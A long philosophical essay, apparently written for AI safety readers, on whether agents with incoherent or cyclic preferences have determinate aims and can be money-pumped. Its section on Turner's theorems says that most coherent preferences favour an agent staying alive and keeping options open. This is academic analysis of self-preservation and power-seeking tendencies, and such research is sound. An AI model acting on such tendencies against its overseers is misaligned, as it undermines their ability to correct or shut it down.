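When choices happen one after another, an observer can explain away a cycle without splitting any of the options. The philosopher Adrian Piper gives an example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (in the chapter "The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality"). Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. We can infer that by the third choice he has changed his mind, and now prefers H to G and G to F. Piper argues that we can always make this inference, so no sequence of choices can show that someone has violated transitivity. The book also quotes Davidson's remark that the theory restricts only a "temporal cross-section" of someone's dispositions to choose.

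The psychologist Ward Edwards dismissed this point as a quibble in 1954, writing that no experiment on choice can mean anything unless we assume that tastes stay constant during it. Piper replies that this is too quick, which seems fair, since needing an assumption doesn't make it true. But evidence can make the assumption more or less plausible. If Cyril went round the same cycle fifty times, changing tastes could explain this only if he changed his mind at least once in every round, always in a way that kept the pattern going. Stable cyclic preferences would be the better explanation, even though his behaviour wouldn't strictly rule out changing tastes.

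Piper's later *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* treats preferences as attitudes to options as the agent conceives them, so a transitivity rule has to specify how the agent must think of the options for the rule to apply. Memory matters because Cyril can't appeal to a change of mind if he takes H over F while remembering his first two rankings and still standing by them.

### Which differences matter?

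In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used the example of Maurice to attack the moderate Humean view, which holds that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are, including intransitive ones. If the Humean lets people distinguish outcomes however they like, transitivity rules out no combination of preferences. If she doesn't, she has to say that certain differences between outcomes give nobody a reason to prefer one to the other, and so that certain single preferences are irrational.

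Broome restricted splitting. He held that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. He also put this as a *rational requirement of indifference*, under which a rational person must be indifferent between outcomes that have no such difference. For Broome, a difference counts if it affects how good the outcome is. If staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, it is worse than staying at home after turning down Rome, and Maurice may distinguish the two.

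This rule is hard to apply without deciding in advance whose preferences are acceptable. Filipović imagines that Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If that feeling counts as making staying at home worse, Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat over a Volkswagen may count too. If it doesn't count, it is unclear why Maurice should ignore something that matters to him.

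Even if Broome is right about rationality, his rule is a poor test of whether an agent has an objective. Grace mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. If the day makes no difference to how good a red ball is, then under Broome's rule the creature is valuing one thing inconsistently. Yet we know exactly what the creature wants, and nothing in its preferences gives it a reason to change.

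In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier looked for a solution that a Humean could accept. Splitting "home" leaves Maurice with four outcomes, which make six pairs. He can face three of these pairs in real choices, but he can only imagine the other three. For example, if he is choosing between home and the mountains, Rome isn't an option, so he can't stay at home having turned it down. Dreier calls preferences over these three imagined pairs *non-practical*.

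As Filipović explains, Dreier uses these preferences as a test. Maurice's new ranking is transitive only if he prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, over going mountaineering. He can check this by imagining a choice between home and the mountains in which staying at home would not be cowardly. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are cyclic again.

Ana fails this test. She cares only about her title and salary, and what she turned down changes neither. So she prefers C to A even after turning down B, but the ranking that seemed to remove her cycle puts "A after turning down B" above C.

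Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, objects that the test also fails people whose reasons are as good as Maurice's. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but she prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed in her own country makes her homesick. If she imagines staying at home after turning down Rome, she would still rather go mountaineering. Dreier could reply that we should split "Rome" for her instead of "home". Mamou allows for such a reply but doubts that people must make all these imaginary comparisons to count as rational.

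Mamou holds that decision theory applies only once we have a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, as Savage intended. Transitivity is then a real constraint, because nobody may revise the description after seeing the preferences. Some other theory has to determine what belongs in the description.

Filipović argues that neither Dreier nor Mamou can find fault with Herb. Herb cares which shares he turned down, so a complete description of an outcome includes them, and he may well have the non-practical preferences that Dreier requires. Filipović would rather describe outcomes coarsely, as things that people can choose and exchange, and accept that rational people sometimes violate transitivity.

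Herb's case is less puzzling if we ask about his objective rather than his rationality. His only objective is a higher return, and a Fiat share pays the same whatever he turned down to buy it. Splitting the outcomes more finely can therefore give us something that his choices maximise, but it won't be his return. The coherence requirement is empty when an agent's choices are our only evidence of its objective, but here we already know what Herb's objective is.

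### Limits on utility functions

We could also try to exclude the twitching creature by limiting what utilities can depend on. One proposal limits them to *states*, meaning snapshots of the world at one time. If only the final state matters, someone who pays to go round Ana's cycle has lost money for nothing, but so has the traveller back from Paris. This would also prevent anyone from caring whether $100 came to them as a gift or by theft, a distinction that Dreier draws.

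Shah agrees that coherence can be more informative about agents that care about states, but wants a reason to think that a given agent does. Training sometimes provides one. Developers often train AI systems by scoring the results of their actions, and a strategy that runs in circles scores badly. This gives us reason to expect a system to care about results, but that expectation rests on facts about its training, not on a coherence theorem.

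A less restrictive approach lets utility depend on how an outcome came about, but only according to a fixed rule. The earlier bet on a fair coin yields a utility of 10 on heads and 2 on tails, so an agent who prefers a guaranteed 5 violates expected utility theory. We could treat a prize won by gambling as a different outcome from the same prize received for certain, and lower the value of the bet to 4. But utilities of 8 and 0 would give that value, as would 100 and –92, and we would learn nothing about her other bets from either pair. Buchak calls this problem *belief and desire proliferation*.

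*Buchak on risk and rationality III* avoids this emptiness with a rule based on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose a cautious agent weights the better of two prizes by the square of its probability, and a coin toss decides whether she gets a prize with utility 10 or one with utility 2. The better prize gets a weight of ¼ and the worse gets ¾, so the bet is worth ¼ × 10 + ¾ × 2 = 4. We can also describe the agent as using the ordinary probabilities, but counting the better prize at half its usual utility and the worse at one and a half times. The bet is then worth ½ × 5 + ½ × 3, which is also 4. This description also constrains her other choices. For example, a coin toss for 20 or 4 must be worth 8 to her, so she will prefer a guaranteed 9.

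Dora's utility function was informative in the same way, since we could use it to work out her preferences between lotteries she hadn't yet compared. To write down the twitching creature's function, though, we must already know what it does after every possible history. With two possible observations and two possible movements at each moment, there are more than a million histories of ten moments.

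This suggests counting only simple utility functions, an idea that also appears in work on inferring people's aims and in David Lewis's limits on the desires an interpreter may attribute to someone. But simplicity isn't enough, because the simplest function gives every outcome the same utility and so fits any behaviour.

### Coherence on the inside

Grace objects to Shah's argument on different grounds. She argues that coherence is a relation between an agent's behaviour and the preferences and beliefs it actually has. An observer may be able to invent preferences that make the creature's twitching coherent, but the creature is still incoherent if its real preferences conflict.

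Suppose an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less access than she had for $5. Perhaps the program only wants to accept offers, in which case it has done well. But if it wants her to have both a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change.

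Grace illustrates how agents can have preferences apart from their behaviour by comparing two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither partner will give way. Both cars are stationary, but the couples differ in what they want, and that affects what they will probably do next.

Grace also argues that coherence can matter without ruling anything out, by making some behaviour more likely. Suppose a creature is willing to give anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. As it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It will then waste less and so pursue much the same ends more effectively. If that is typical, agents that become more coherent will usually also become more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

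It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace notes that humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), the pressure has an effect only if the agent can detect its incoherence, can alter its preferences, stands to lose enough to make changing worthwhile, and treats the loss as a reason to change. The agent might instead conclude that losing money is good, because each exchange that led to the loss was good.

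If Grace is right, coherence is a substantive requirement, but an agent can want things without meeting it. The assistant program has a reason to change only because it already wants something. Grace hesitates to call its inconsistent rankings "preferences" and considers "decision criteria" instead, such as a disposition to choose X when offered X and Y.

### When coherence is evidence

Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has worked out more exactly when we can infer something about an agent's behaviour from its coherence. Suppose a job candidate can either sign contract C today or wait and choose between A and B tomorrow. We know only that she ranks the three contracts coherently and without ties. In four of the six possible rankings, A or B comes first, so she should wait. In the other two, she should sign. If we have no reason to think one ranking more likely than another, the probability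 that she waits is 2/3, compared with 1/2 for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

Turner's theorems extend this kind of counting to preferences over lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that coherent preferences correspond to utility functions, and swapping two outcomes in the preferences swaps their utilities. So if most ways of reassigning a given set of utilities among the outcomes favour some course of action, most of the corresponding preferences favour it too. In the situations the theorems cover, most of these preferences favour staying alive and keeping options open.

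The result depends on what the preferences are about. Suppose the candidate has preferences over whole histories, and that if she signs C today, she will either whistle tomorrow or not. Signing now can lead to either of two histories, and so can waiting, since she can then take A or B. Of the 24 ways to rank these four histories, 12 put one that begins with signing at the top, so learning that she is coherent no longer gives us any reason to expect her to wait.

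Turner's account therefore agrees with Shah's about histories and with Grace's about many ordinary cases. However, it gives the odds of a behaviour without identifying the agent's aim. We can expect the candidate to wait without knowing which contract she wants, and the odds would change if we knew anything about her tastes.

### Is coherence enough?

Coherence alone does not give an agent an objective in any interesting sense. The twitching creature's objective is representable, because a utility function matches its behaviour, and optimisable, because whatever it does counts as best. But the utility functions that fit range from one that values only its exact sequence of movements to one that is indifferent between all outcomes, and its behaviour gives us no reason to think that it is aiming at anything. To learn more from its coherence, we would need to know at least what kind of thing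 it cares about.

We need similar knowledge to show that an agent is incoherent. Ana's preferences are cyclic only because she doesn't care which contract she turned down. Someone who argues that she has no objective because her preferences are cyclic is already relying on a fact about what she wants.

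## Does an agent with incoherent preferences lack determinate aims?

We assumed that Ana wants prestige and money, and then found that her preferences among the three contracts form a cycle. Davidson's work gives us reason to doubt that anyone could learn these things in that order. Our evidence for both is what she says and does. If a cycle is a sign that we have misread her, we can't first establish what she wants and then conclude that her preferences are inconsistent.

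If Davidson's argument works, a sufficiently incoherent agent would have no determinate aim for an observer to find, rather than one that is merely easy to misread.

### From one apple to a whole mind

Suppose a man choosing between an apple and a pear points to the apple. An observer who records "he chose the apple" has assumed that the man meant to point, that he meant his pointing to show his choice, and that he believed the object was an apple. If he thought it was a wax ornament, the same movement would show a different preference. Davidson concluded that no single act reveals a preference, and that we can attribute one only along with many other attitudes.

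Attitudes also depend on one another for their content. Gozzano (1999), in *Davidson on Rationality and Irrationality*, quotes Davidson's question about whether the ancients who supposedly believed that the earth was flat believed it of this earth. Our earth is one of several large, cool bodies circling a hot star, and if someone believes none of this, it is less clear that he is thinking about our planet. Similarly, Ana can hardly want a full professorship unless she has many true beliefs about universities and jobs.

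Davidson argued that the attitudes we attribute to someone must form a largely rational pattern. When we explain an action by a belief and a desire, we show that the action was reasonable given both. Achilles puts on his armour because he wants to avenge Patroclus and believes that returning to battle will let him do it. If he believed that fighting would make revenge impossible, his wish for revenge would not explain why he put it on. So we choose between accounts of someone's mind partly by asking which makes the person consistent and mostly right about the world. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. Davidson thought observers had to follow it, because without it they could not identify anyone's attitudes, including the mistaken ones.

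The argument so far allows that a thoroughly confused person might have preferences that nobody can discover. Davidson ruled this out by holding that rationality is part of what it is to have attitudes, as transitivity is part of what it is to have a length. If rod A seemed longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, we would blame our test, or suppose that the rods had changed size between comparisons, before we denied that "longer than" is transitive.

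In "Psychology as Philosophy", a 1971 lecture, Davidson considered a man said to prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a* at one time, without a change of mind. He did not think anyone could clearly say what should convince us that such a man existed. We can make sense of a preference, he wrote, only "against a background of coherent attitudes", though he conceded that his example was less extreme than the comparable case in physics.

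Davidson and Merrill Carlsmith asked subjects to make the same pairwise choices in session after session, using options complicated enough that nobody could remember earlier answers. Cycles became rarer and had almost vanished after six sessions, although the subjects received no feedback. When Davidson took each person's real preference to be whichever option he had chosen more often overall, hardly any inconsistency remained. He thought this showed how readily we dismiss a cycle as a mistake. But the result fits just as well with the idea that these people had consistent preferences from the start and expressed them with some error. That would be an empirical finding about the subjects, which could have turned out differently, so it gives little support to the claim that preferences *must* be coherent.

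### One cycle or general confusion?

Davidson's argument could be taken to rule out even a single cycle of preferences, or only a mind that is largely incoherent. His remark about the man with three preferences suggests the stricter reading, but the reason he gave for it, that preferences need a coherent background, supports only the more lenient one.

*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* holds that someone who ranks an option highest at one moment and lowest at the next has "no genuine preference at all". It also holds that part of genuinely preferring F to G and G to H is preferring F to H. Ana ranks A over B and B over C, which commits her to ranking A over C. Since she takes C over A, her rankings express no genuine preference among the contracts by this strict standard.

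That seems too harsh. Ana would be delighted with a full professorship at $6,000, and she would take any of the three contracts she has been offered over an assistant professorship at $5,000. Her conflicting preferences among those three contracts do not seem to cancel these other preferences, or the general liking for rank and pay that explains them.

We can say that Ana would like a better title without assigning her a number, so her preferences don't need to be as consistent as comparisons of length. The comparison with length makes the local reading tempting because, as Davidson pointed out, no object can have a consistent place in the ranking unless "longer than" is transitive without exception. The apple and armour examples don't require exceptionless consistency either. They show only that each attitude needs many others that fit with it.

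In a later essay, from 1985, Davidson imagines a renter very like Ana. The renter prefers a large house to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, but prefers the small one to the large one because it is so much cheaper. When Davidson asks which house to take if all three are available, the renter chooses the large one and explains that the small one is preferable to it only when the medium one is unavailable.

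Davidson admits that he may have trouble explaining what is irrational about this. He concludes that he was wrong to ask the renter to accept the principles of decision theory. He thinks that everyone who has attitudes already follows those principles most of the time, so a person who violates them violates her own standards. This answer treats the renter as having preferences. Davidson adds that there is no definite list of basic principles, and that nobody can settle in advance which kinds of deviation, or how much of each, we will be able to understand.

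He set a clearer limit on incoherence in beliefs. Someone can believe that he is bald and also believe that he is not, as long as he doesn't put the two beliefs together. But nothing he said or did would be good enough evidence that he believed "I am bald and not bald". We could set a similar limit for preferences. Ana can hold each of her three rankings, but if she said all together that A was better than B, B than C, and C than A, in exactly the same respect, we would start to wonder what she meant by "better".

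Felix, by contrast, takes the higher salary in about half his choices and the lower salary in the rest, and treats titles the same way. Nothing he notices, believes or says makes any difference to which he takes. We have no more reason to say that he wants money than that he wants to avoid it. Davidson's argument is persuasive about Felix, who seems to have no determinate aim in choosing jobs. It doesn't follow that Ana lacks one, and the argument doesn't establish how closely an agent's choices must resemble Felix's before the agent has no determinate aim.

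### Lewis's rules for interpreting Karl

David Lewis gave the problem a more systematic form in 1974. He imagined an interpreter who knows all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including how Karl's body would move in any circumstances, and has to work out what Karl believes and wants. This task is known as *radical interpretation*. Under Lewis's *principle of rationalisation*, as Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe it, the interpreter assigns beliefs and desires that make Karl's behaviour maximise expected utility. Lewis's principle of charity also requires those beliefs to be reasonable given Karl's evidence. Lewis regarded decision theory as common sense about people, set out systematically.

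These principles leave too many possibilities open. Suppose Karl smells coffee and walks to the kitchen. On the obvious account, his credence that he will find coffee there is 0.9. He values coffee at 10 and finding none at 0, so going to the kitchen is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. On a rival account, his credence is 0.9 that he will find mould, and he values mould at 10 and finding none at 0. Going to the kitchen is again worth 9. His evidence doesn't rule out the rival account, which can add that Karl has always taken the smell of coffee as a sign of mould. On both accounts, he updates his beliefs correctly and does what is best given his beliefs and values.

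Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, explains that Lewis dealt with such cases by limiting the content of *eligible* systems of belief and desire, meaning those a person could really have. Both accounts of Karl are coherent, so his coherence can't be what makes it true that he wants coffee. If his aim is determinate, that is partly because these limits rule out some aims.

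Elliott argues that Lewis was right that choices radically underdetermine beliefs and desires, and that this only appears to conflict with the uniqueness part of Savage's theorem. The apparent conflict arises from the way such theorems represent choices. In Savage's theorem, the options are acts, each of which has a particular outcome in each state of the world. An observer who sees Karl walk to the kitchen doesn't yet know which act Karl thinks he is choosing. It could be the one that yields coffee in most states or the one that yields mould. The theorem gives a unique answer only after somebody has described the choice in terms that reveal much of what Karl has in mind.

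### How an irrational person can have definite desires

Lewis accepted that interpretation sometimes has no single right answer. His example, which Hattiangadi and Stefánsson quote, was "the confused desires of the compulsive thief". Two accounts of what the thief wants may fit him equally well because his desires are themselves unsettled. But if the accounts differed more than his state of mind could explain, Lewis took this as a sign that we had not yet found all the principles of interpretation.

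Whether Ana resembles the thief depends less on her behaviour than one might expect. Elliott explains that Lewis came to think mental states are physical states, such as brain states, picked out by what they *typically* do. A brain state is a desire for prestige if, in typical people, it does roughly what common sense expects of such a desire. For instance, it might lead them to choose the grander of two titles at equal pay, and to mind when a colleague is promoted first. Karl has that desire if he is in that state, even if it has quite different effects in him.

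Suppose a brain state typically leads people to give up as much as $700 a year for each step in academic rank. Someone in whom it works normally will prefer A to B and B to C, because each preferred job is one step up and costs her $500. She will also prefer A to C, because two steps are worth up to $1,400 to her and cost only $1,000. Dora has this ranking. If Ana is in the same state, then on Lewis's theory she wants what Dora wants, to the same degree, and her taking C over A is a fault in how the desire operates in her. Her pairwise rankings still form a cycle, but they are poor evidence of how she weighs rank against pay. If she is in no such state, or in a mixture of several, how she weighs them may be as unsettled as the thief's desires, though she would still want both.

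Coherence still matters on this theory, because Lewis took common sense to describe typical people as roughly maximising expected utility. Elliott notes that the description only has to be close enough, and that any individual may depart from it a great deal. But if everyone were like Felix, their brain states would have no typical roles of the right kind. An incoherent individual can therefore have determinate aims, but seems to have them because others are more coherent.

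It would be strange if Ana's desires became less definite because other people grew more confused. Lewis partly answered this by counting possible individuals as well as actual ones when deciding what is typical. But the result then depends on which possible individuals we count, and Elliott is not sure that a statistical notion of typicality is the best one.

### What decision theory can't supply

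Davidson and Lewis both relied on the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem to infer beliefs and desires from preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this theorem and its existing rivals all fail as tools of radical interpretation. Each either leaves open what the agent believes and desires, sets conditions that ordinary people don't meet, or requires information the interpreter can't have.

The Bolker–Jeffrey theorem leaves the answer open, as the earlier example of two gardeners who agreed about every piece of weather news showed. In an example from Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, a woman called Karla has preferences that satisfy all the theorem's conditions but don't settle whether she thinks a successful career and snow in London is more likely than a successful career and snow in Copenhagen.

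This causes particular trouble for Davidson, who wanted to use a speaker's preferences to find out which sentences she holds true, and then to translate her words so that most of those sentences come out true. Suppose two probability functions fit Karla's preferences equally well, but one gives her first sentence a probability of 0.6 and her second 0.4, while the other reverses the two. If she holds true whatever she thinks more likely than not, which sentence she holds true depends on which function we use, so the two functions may lead to different translations. This differs from the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, to which Davidson sometimes compared such differences, because a day that is hotter than another on one scale is always hotter on the other scale too.

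Savage's stronger assumptions avoid this problem, but they require the agent to have preferences even about acts that yield the same outcome whatever happens. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everybody, she needs a preference about an act that has the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. A later version of the theorem, by Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu, needs only two such acts, but it is hard to see how anyone could perform even one. If having such preferences were part of what it is to have desires, nobody would have any desires.

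Other theorists keep Jeffrey's modest conditions and add information. James Joyce adds facts about which propositions the agent is more confident of, which is part of what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditional statements. For example, Karla might prefer learning "if there is chicken for dinner, there will be white wine" to learning "if there is beef, there will be beer." A host can see whether she takes chicken and wine over beef and beer, but her choices at the table won't reveal which conditional she prefers. Asking her would help only if the interpreter already understood her language.

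Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the prospects of finding a decision theory that succeeds are bleak, but they don't claim that every possible one must fail. They also assume that there are facts about what Karla believes and wants, which the interpreter has to get right. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept the remaining indeterminacy and say that Karla has no definite opinion about the snow.

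Neither response identifies a problem specific to Ana. The problem with the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem affects even agents who satisfy all its conditions, so it gives no reason to think incoherent agents have less determinate aims than coherent ones. The problem with Savage's theorem is evidence against the precondition claim, because people plainly have desires without satisfying his conditions. This leaves Davidson's looser idea that attitudes come in largely rational patterns. He and Lewis had hoped that decision theory would make this idea precise, and without decision theory it doesn't specify how rational a pattern has to be.

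### Preferences without speech

Patrick Suppes, who had run experiments on decision making with Davidson, thought Davidson set too strict a standard for identifying a preference. Davidson held that we can't properly understand people's choices without also interpreting their speech. A man who takes an apple over a pear may be choosing what is red, what is on his left, or what he saw first. Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replies that telling these apart is an ordinary problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. An experimenter can put the apple on the right, or offer a green one. Researchers have learned a great deal in this way about which foods and sugar solutions animals prefer, without any speech to interpret.

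Suppes also rejects Davidson's view that only creatures with language have beliefs. A dog waiting at the door seems to expect its owner. Babies who crawl soon learn what they can and can't manage, well before they produce single words at around 22 months and long before they have any concept of truth or error. Suppes doubts that adults can adequately explain many of their most important decisions, so their speech may be a poor guide to their reasons.

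His point about design suggests an answer to Davidson's question about what should convince us that someone's preferences form a cycle. Suppose a monkey chooses grapes over nuts, nuts over banana, and banana over grapes, hundreds of times, while the experimenter varies the position of the food, the order of the trials and how hungry the monkey is. We would have as much evidence for each of the three preferences as we have for most claims about what animals like, and it would be arbitrary to accept any two and reject the third.

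Davidson could reply, with a point from a passage that Suppes quotes, that however often we repeat the test, we still have to decide what the subject regards as the same option. As with Ana's contracts, the experimenter has to assume that the monkey doesn't care what it is turning down, so even a well-designed experiment finds the cycle against a background of other attitudes. But this reply helps only the global reading, because the local reading implies that there could never be a cycle, and the experimenter can find one when enough background is in place.

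A more general disagreement concerns laws. Davidson thought that psychology could have only rough generalisations about attitudes, because anyone who attributes attitudes has to keep adjusting the whole account to make the person rational. Suppes offers a counterexample from research on how children learn concepts in elementary mathematics. In each trial, a child who hasn't yet grasped the concept has a fixed probability *c* of grasping it. Until then, she answers correctly with probability *p*, and afterwards she is always right. The probability of a correct answer on trial *n* is therefore

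1 – (1 – *p*)(1 – *c*)ⁿ⁻¹.

If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, the probability is 0.5 on the first trial, 0.6 on the second and 0.68 on the third. Nobody can observe when a particular child learns, but the model predicts the pattern of answers, including how late the last mistake is likely to come.

The model attributes knowledge to children without treating each of their answers as reasonable. It treats answers given before a child has learned the concept as chance. We could treat choices similarly, attributing a stable preference with some probability of error, which would suit the subjects in Davidson's experiment. As Davidson could point out, the model still relies on a rational connection between knowing a concept and getting the answers right. But this is a single connection, which is much less than coherence across a whole mind.

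### Is there room for real irrationality?

If attitudes have to form a rational pattern, every apparent case of irrationality might turn out to be a mistake by the interpreter. Davidson did not want this result, because he thought people really do act against their better judgement and deceive themselves. Gozzano discusses his example of Carlos, who buys one lottery ticket and knows how lotteries work, but borrows against the money he expects to win and tries to use the ticket as collateral. Carlos seems to believe both that he will probably lose and that he will probably win.

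Davidson's explanation starts from the idea that one mental state can cause another without being a reason for it. This often happens between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* repeats an example in which someone grows a beautiful flower to lure a neighbour into the garden. The gardener's desire causes the neighbour's desire to see the flower, but is no reason for it. Davidson suggested that the same thing can happen inside one person if the mind has partly separate divisions. Carlos's wish for money causes his belief that he will win, and the separation keeps that belief away from what he knows about the odds. Each division has to be more consistent than the whole mind, or the divisions would not help to explain anything.

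Gozzano asks whether these divisions are compatible with Davidson's view that a belief gets its content from its relations to other beliefs. Carlos's belief that he will win is about a lottery only because he also knows what tickets and prizes are. That knowledge therefore has to be in the same division as the belief, while the closely related knowledge that one ticket rarely wins has to be outside it. Davidson allowed the divisions to overlap, which makes this possible, but the theory doesn't explain why the boundary falls there. He also saw a conflict with the principle of charity, under which interpreters should look for one consistent mind. If we could add a division whenever someone's attitudes clashed, we could make anyone rational, much as we can remove any preference cycle by splitting outcomes.

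Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, argues against the requirement that each division be fairly rational. A *module* is roughly a part of the mind that does a job of its own, and Gibson describes one modelled on Freud's id, in which wishes lead to imagined fulfilment regardless of evidence. If such a module is even scientifically possible, whether or not Freud was right about actual people, then it can't be a conceptual truth that beliefs and desires occur only in largely rational patterns.

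A follower of Davidson will probably argue that a state no evidence can affect is not a belief, so the states in this module are not beliefs and desires. Gibson rejects several defences of this type, including the suggestion that the module's workings belong to the brain and not to the person. If such a defence succeeds, "desire" applies only to states that belong to a mostly rational pattern, and an agent without such a pattern has no desires by definition. But something in the agent might still push it steadily towards food or comfort, and we would need a further argument to show that this was not an aim.

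## Do money pumps show that incoherent agents defeat their own aims?

Money pumps are meant to show that even if Ana's aims are determinate, her cyclic preferences may lead her to defeat them. Davidson, Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey published the first example of a money pump in 1955. They credited it to Norman Dalkey and may have meant only to show that someone like Ana would regret whichever contract she took. In the version that opens *Money-Pump Arguments*, a dean exploits a professor who has Ana's three preferences.

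### The dean's offers

Suppose Ana holds contract A, the full professorship. The dean offers to swap it for C, the better-paid assistant professorship, if she pays a dollar. She prefers C, and a dollar is trivial compared with the difference in pay, so she accepts. She then pays another dollar to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and three dollars less, and the dean can repeat the same offers.

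The scheme works only if Ana would pay at least a little to get what she prefers. That seems safe to assume, since it would be odd to prefer C to A but refuse to pay a cent to swap A for C. The scheme also works only if she treats each offer as though it were the last, which is a more serious weakness.

If Ana knows from the start which three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. Once she held B, she would pay to exchange it for A, so exchanging C for B would leave her with A and three dollars poorer than when she started. She would rather keep C, so she will refuse the second offer, which makes it safe to accept the first. She ends up having paid one dollar for C, which she prefers to A, and has not paid for anything she could have kept for free.

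Gustafsson answers with a different scheme, which he developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Ana again holds A and knows everything in advance. The dean makes these offers in order and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep A and pay a dollar.
2. Exchange A for B, free of charge.
3. Exchange A for C, free of charge.

If she refuses all three, she keeps A and pays nothing. But she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means ending up with C, and since she prefers B to C, she would accept B. Refusing the first offer therefore means ending up with B, and since she prefers A to B even with a dollar less, she pays the dollar. Foresight protected her from the first scheme, but here she pays because she can predict her later choices. By adding rounds, the dean could charge her more than a million dollars, as long as her preferences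 among the contracts stayed the same as the total grew.

An earlier repair of the argument, in which the exploiter repeats offers that the victim has refused, required her to keep trusting her own judgement after a choice she knew was a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this requirement because every choice that Ana would make ends the dealings. They need to assume only that she is rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as she has made no mistake.

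Gustafsson doubts that Ana can escape by resolving at the outset to refuse all three offers. When the third offer comes, she prefers C to A, and the dean can no longer charge her anything, so her reason for the resolution is gone. If she keeps A anyway, she acts against her own preference. If she keeps it because she has come to prefer A to C, she has given up her cyclic preferences, which is what the argument was meant to persuade her to do.

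Acting against a preference looks less foolish if we ask whether it serves Ana's aims instead of whether it is rational. If she refuses every offer, she ends up with the same post as if she had paid, and a dollar more. The resolution to refuse therefore serves her desire for prestige and money better than following her preferences one choice at a time. She loses the dollar by letting the cycle settle every choice, and someone who kept what she wanted firmly enough in mind might not do that.

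Gustafsson does not claim that schemes like the dean's are likely. He holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on luck, so a single possible situation is enough for his argument. But a prediction about real agents also depends on how often they meet such schemes. *Math for AI safety* suggests that because an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to go round a cycle, competition may select for agents that behave like maximisers. In the original scheme, however, an agent that looks ahead stops at C. Competition would therefore have this effect only if agents don't look ahead, or if rivals know their preferences well enough to arrange the offers in the right order.

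### One price for a life

Incoherence can leave an agent worse off even when nobody is trying to exploit it. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues this in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. His options range from a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000 and saves one life to hygiene training for nurses that costs $10,000 and saves an expected hundred lives.

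Suppose one of Robert's wards spends $500,000 for each additional life it saves, and another spends $50,000. Moving $500,000 from the first ward to the second loses one life and saves ten. He can keep saving more lives this way until an additional life costs the same to save in both wards. So if he is saving as many lives as he can, he behaves as though he put a single price on a life, even if he doesn't care about money and finds the idea offensive.

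Yudkowsky adds that some options are too large for the budget. With $4,000,000 left, Robert has to pass up a $5,000,000 programme that would save fifteen people and may settle for one that saves eight, although the larger programme costs less per life. Yudkowsky also notes that Robert doesn't need to have the price in mind. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects everything above $600,000, and has no options in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

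The argument also works if Robert cares about some lives more than others. Suppose he moves money to save two children instead of eight old people, and elsewhere moves money to save four old people instead of two children. He has saved as many children as before and four fewer old people. However much more he values a child's life, he has wasted four lives he wanted to save.

This seems to me a better case against incoherence than the dean's offers, because it needs no exploiter and the losses can be enormous. But it doesn't show that Robert must have a settled rate of exchange between saving children and saving old people. Without one, he can still avoid waste by choosing any division of the budget where saving more people in one group would mean saving fewer in the other. An observer might later work out a rate that fits his choice, but that wouldn't show that Robert preferred that rate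 to the others he could have followed.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

Yudkowsky presents the hospital result as one of many coherence theorems. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* describes these as proofs that an agent's beliefs or behaviour must be consistent in some way "or else penalty Y happens". The penalty is usually that the agent pursues a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Many people working on AI safety have taken the theorems to prove that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.

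Thornley reviews the theorems that people cite and argues that none of them proves this. The representation theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey establish nothing about what happens to agents who violate their conditions. Cox's theorem gives conditions under which degrees of belief behave like probabilities, and doesn't concern preferences. *Dutch book* arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, but they too constrain only beliefs.

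The complete class theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest. It states that a policy for acting on observations is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities. But as Arbital describes it, the theorem assumes the agent already has a utility function over outcomes. This means it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't be a reason for having them.

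Thornley accepts that one can prove the narrower claim that agents with cyclic preferences are liable to pursue dominated strategies. This applies to Ana, but the disagreement is about agents like Ben, whose preferences have gaps.

### The career Ben turned down

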